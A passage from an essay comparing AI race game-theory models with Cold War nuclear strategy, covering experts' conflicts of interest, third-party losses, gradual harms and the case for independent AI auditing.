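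J. Nathan Matias, who studies how technology affects communities, focuses more on what the experts stand to gain. In *Strange Stability*, an essay on Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, Matias (2026) suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may now work as "stability" did in the Cold War, as words that insiders can define to suit themselves. Matias also retells Wilson's account of a famous 1968 *Scientific American* article in which Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin opposed missile defence. According to Wilson, their draft had supported it, the magazine's editors steered them to the other side, and both men had contracts with weapons makers. If so, Bethe's later fight against Safeguard is weaker evidence of the scientists' independence than it seems.

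AI company employees have a more direct interest than Bethe did, since many own shares in the companies building the technology they warn about. It is unclear which way this biases them. Warning of enormous danger makes the product sound powerful, but it also invites regulation, and Coxon gave up a job to issue such a warning. Matias admits that independent researchers who call for outside evaluation of AI are also making a financial argument.

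### Old gaps in the new models

The AI race models, like those of the nuclear strategists, treat each player as a single decision-maker. Ellsberg treated a government as one person comparing losses, and Tan treats a state the same way. But in the United States companies build the AI, and their staff disagree about whether to continue. A president who signed a truce with China would have to make several companies obey it. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent job, as it was with nuclear weapons.

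People outside the race still have no say in it, and their losses often aren't counted. In the version of Tan's model where both states can hold back, a state that races alone can expect to gain 24 if the prize is worth 150 and it would lose 100 in a disaster. If the rest of the world would also lose 400 in that disaster, a government that counted those losses would expect to lose 176 by racing alone, and would hold back if its rival did. West Germans were in much the same position as the rest of the world in the Carte Blanche exercise, which simulated nuclear bombing of their country.

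Armstrong's and Tan's models also leave out gradual harm, because in both the AI either works or causes a disaster. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects that this all-or-nothing picture comes from the early Cold War, before scientists had studied nuclear winter. It compares AI to a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict, and gives disinformation and political polarisation as examples that have already begun. Race models could include gradual harm that increases with speed, but most don't.

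Accidents, however, are more central to the AI models than to Schelling's. He had to add false alarms to a model of deliberate attack, whereas in the AI models the accident is the catastrophe. Using one such model, Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, found that better safety research can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Yet the cause of the accident is still a setting that somebody chooses, as it was in Schelling's model.

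Every race model described here also allows for both countries losing, a possibility that politicians tend to ignore. Schelling had made that point about nuclear war by 1960. The NonZero Newsletter criticizes people who treat AI as a contest that one country wins, because both could lose if, for example, one mistook a computer failure for a cyberattack and struck back.

The lack of evidence should be the easiest gap to close. The planners who ignored fire had two burned cities and a series of tests designed not to start fires. AI, by contrast, is already in use, so its failures can be counted. Matias wants universities, auditing firms and public bodies to employ people to do that work independently, as they do for medicines and cars. They could start with released systems. The most powerful models are often still unreleased, and outsiders depend on what the companies choose to tell them.
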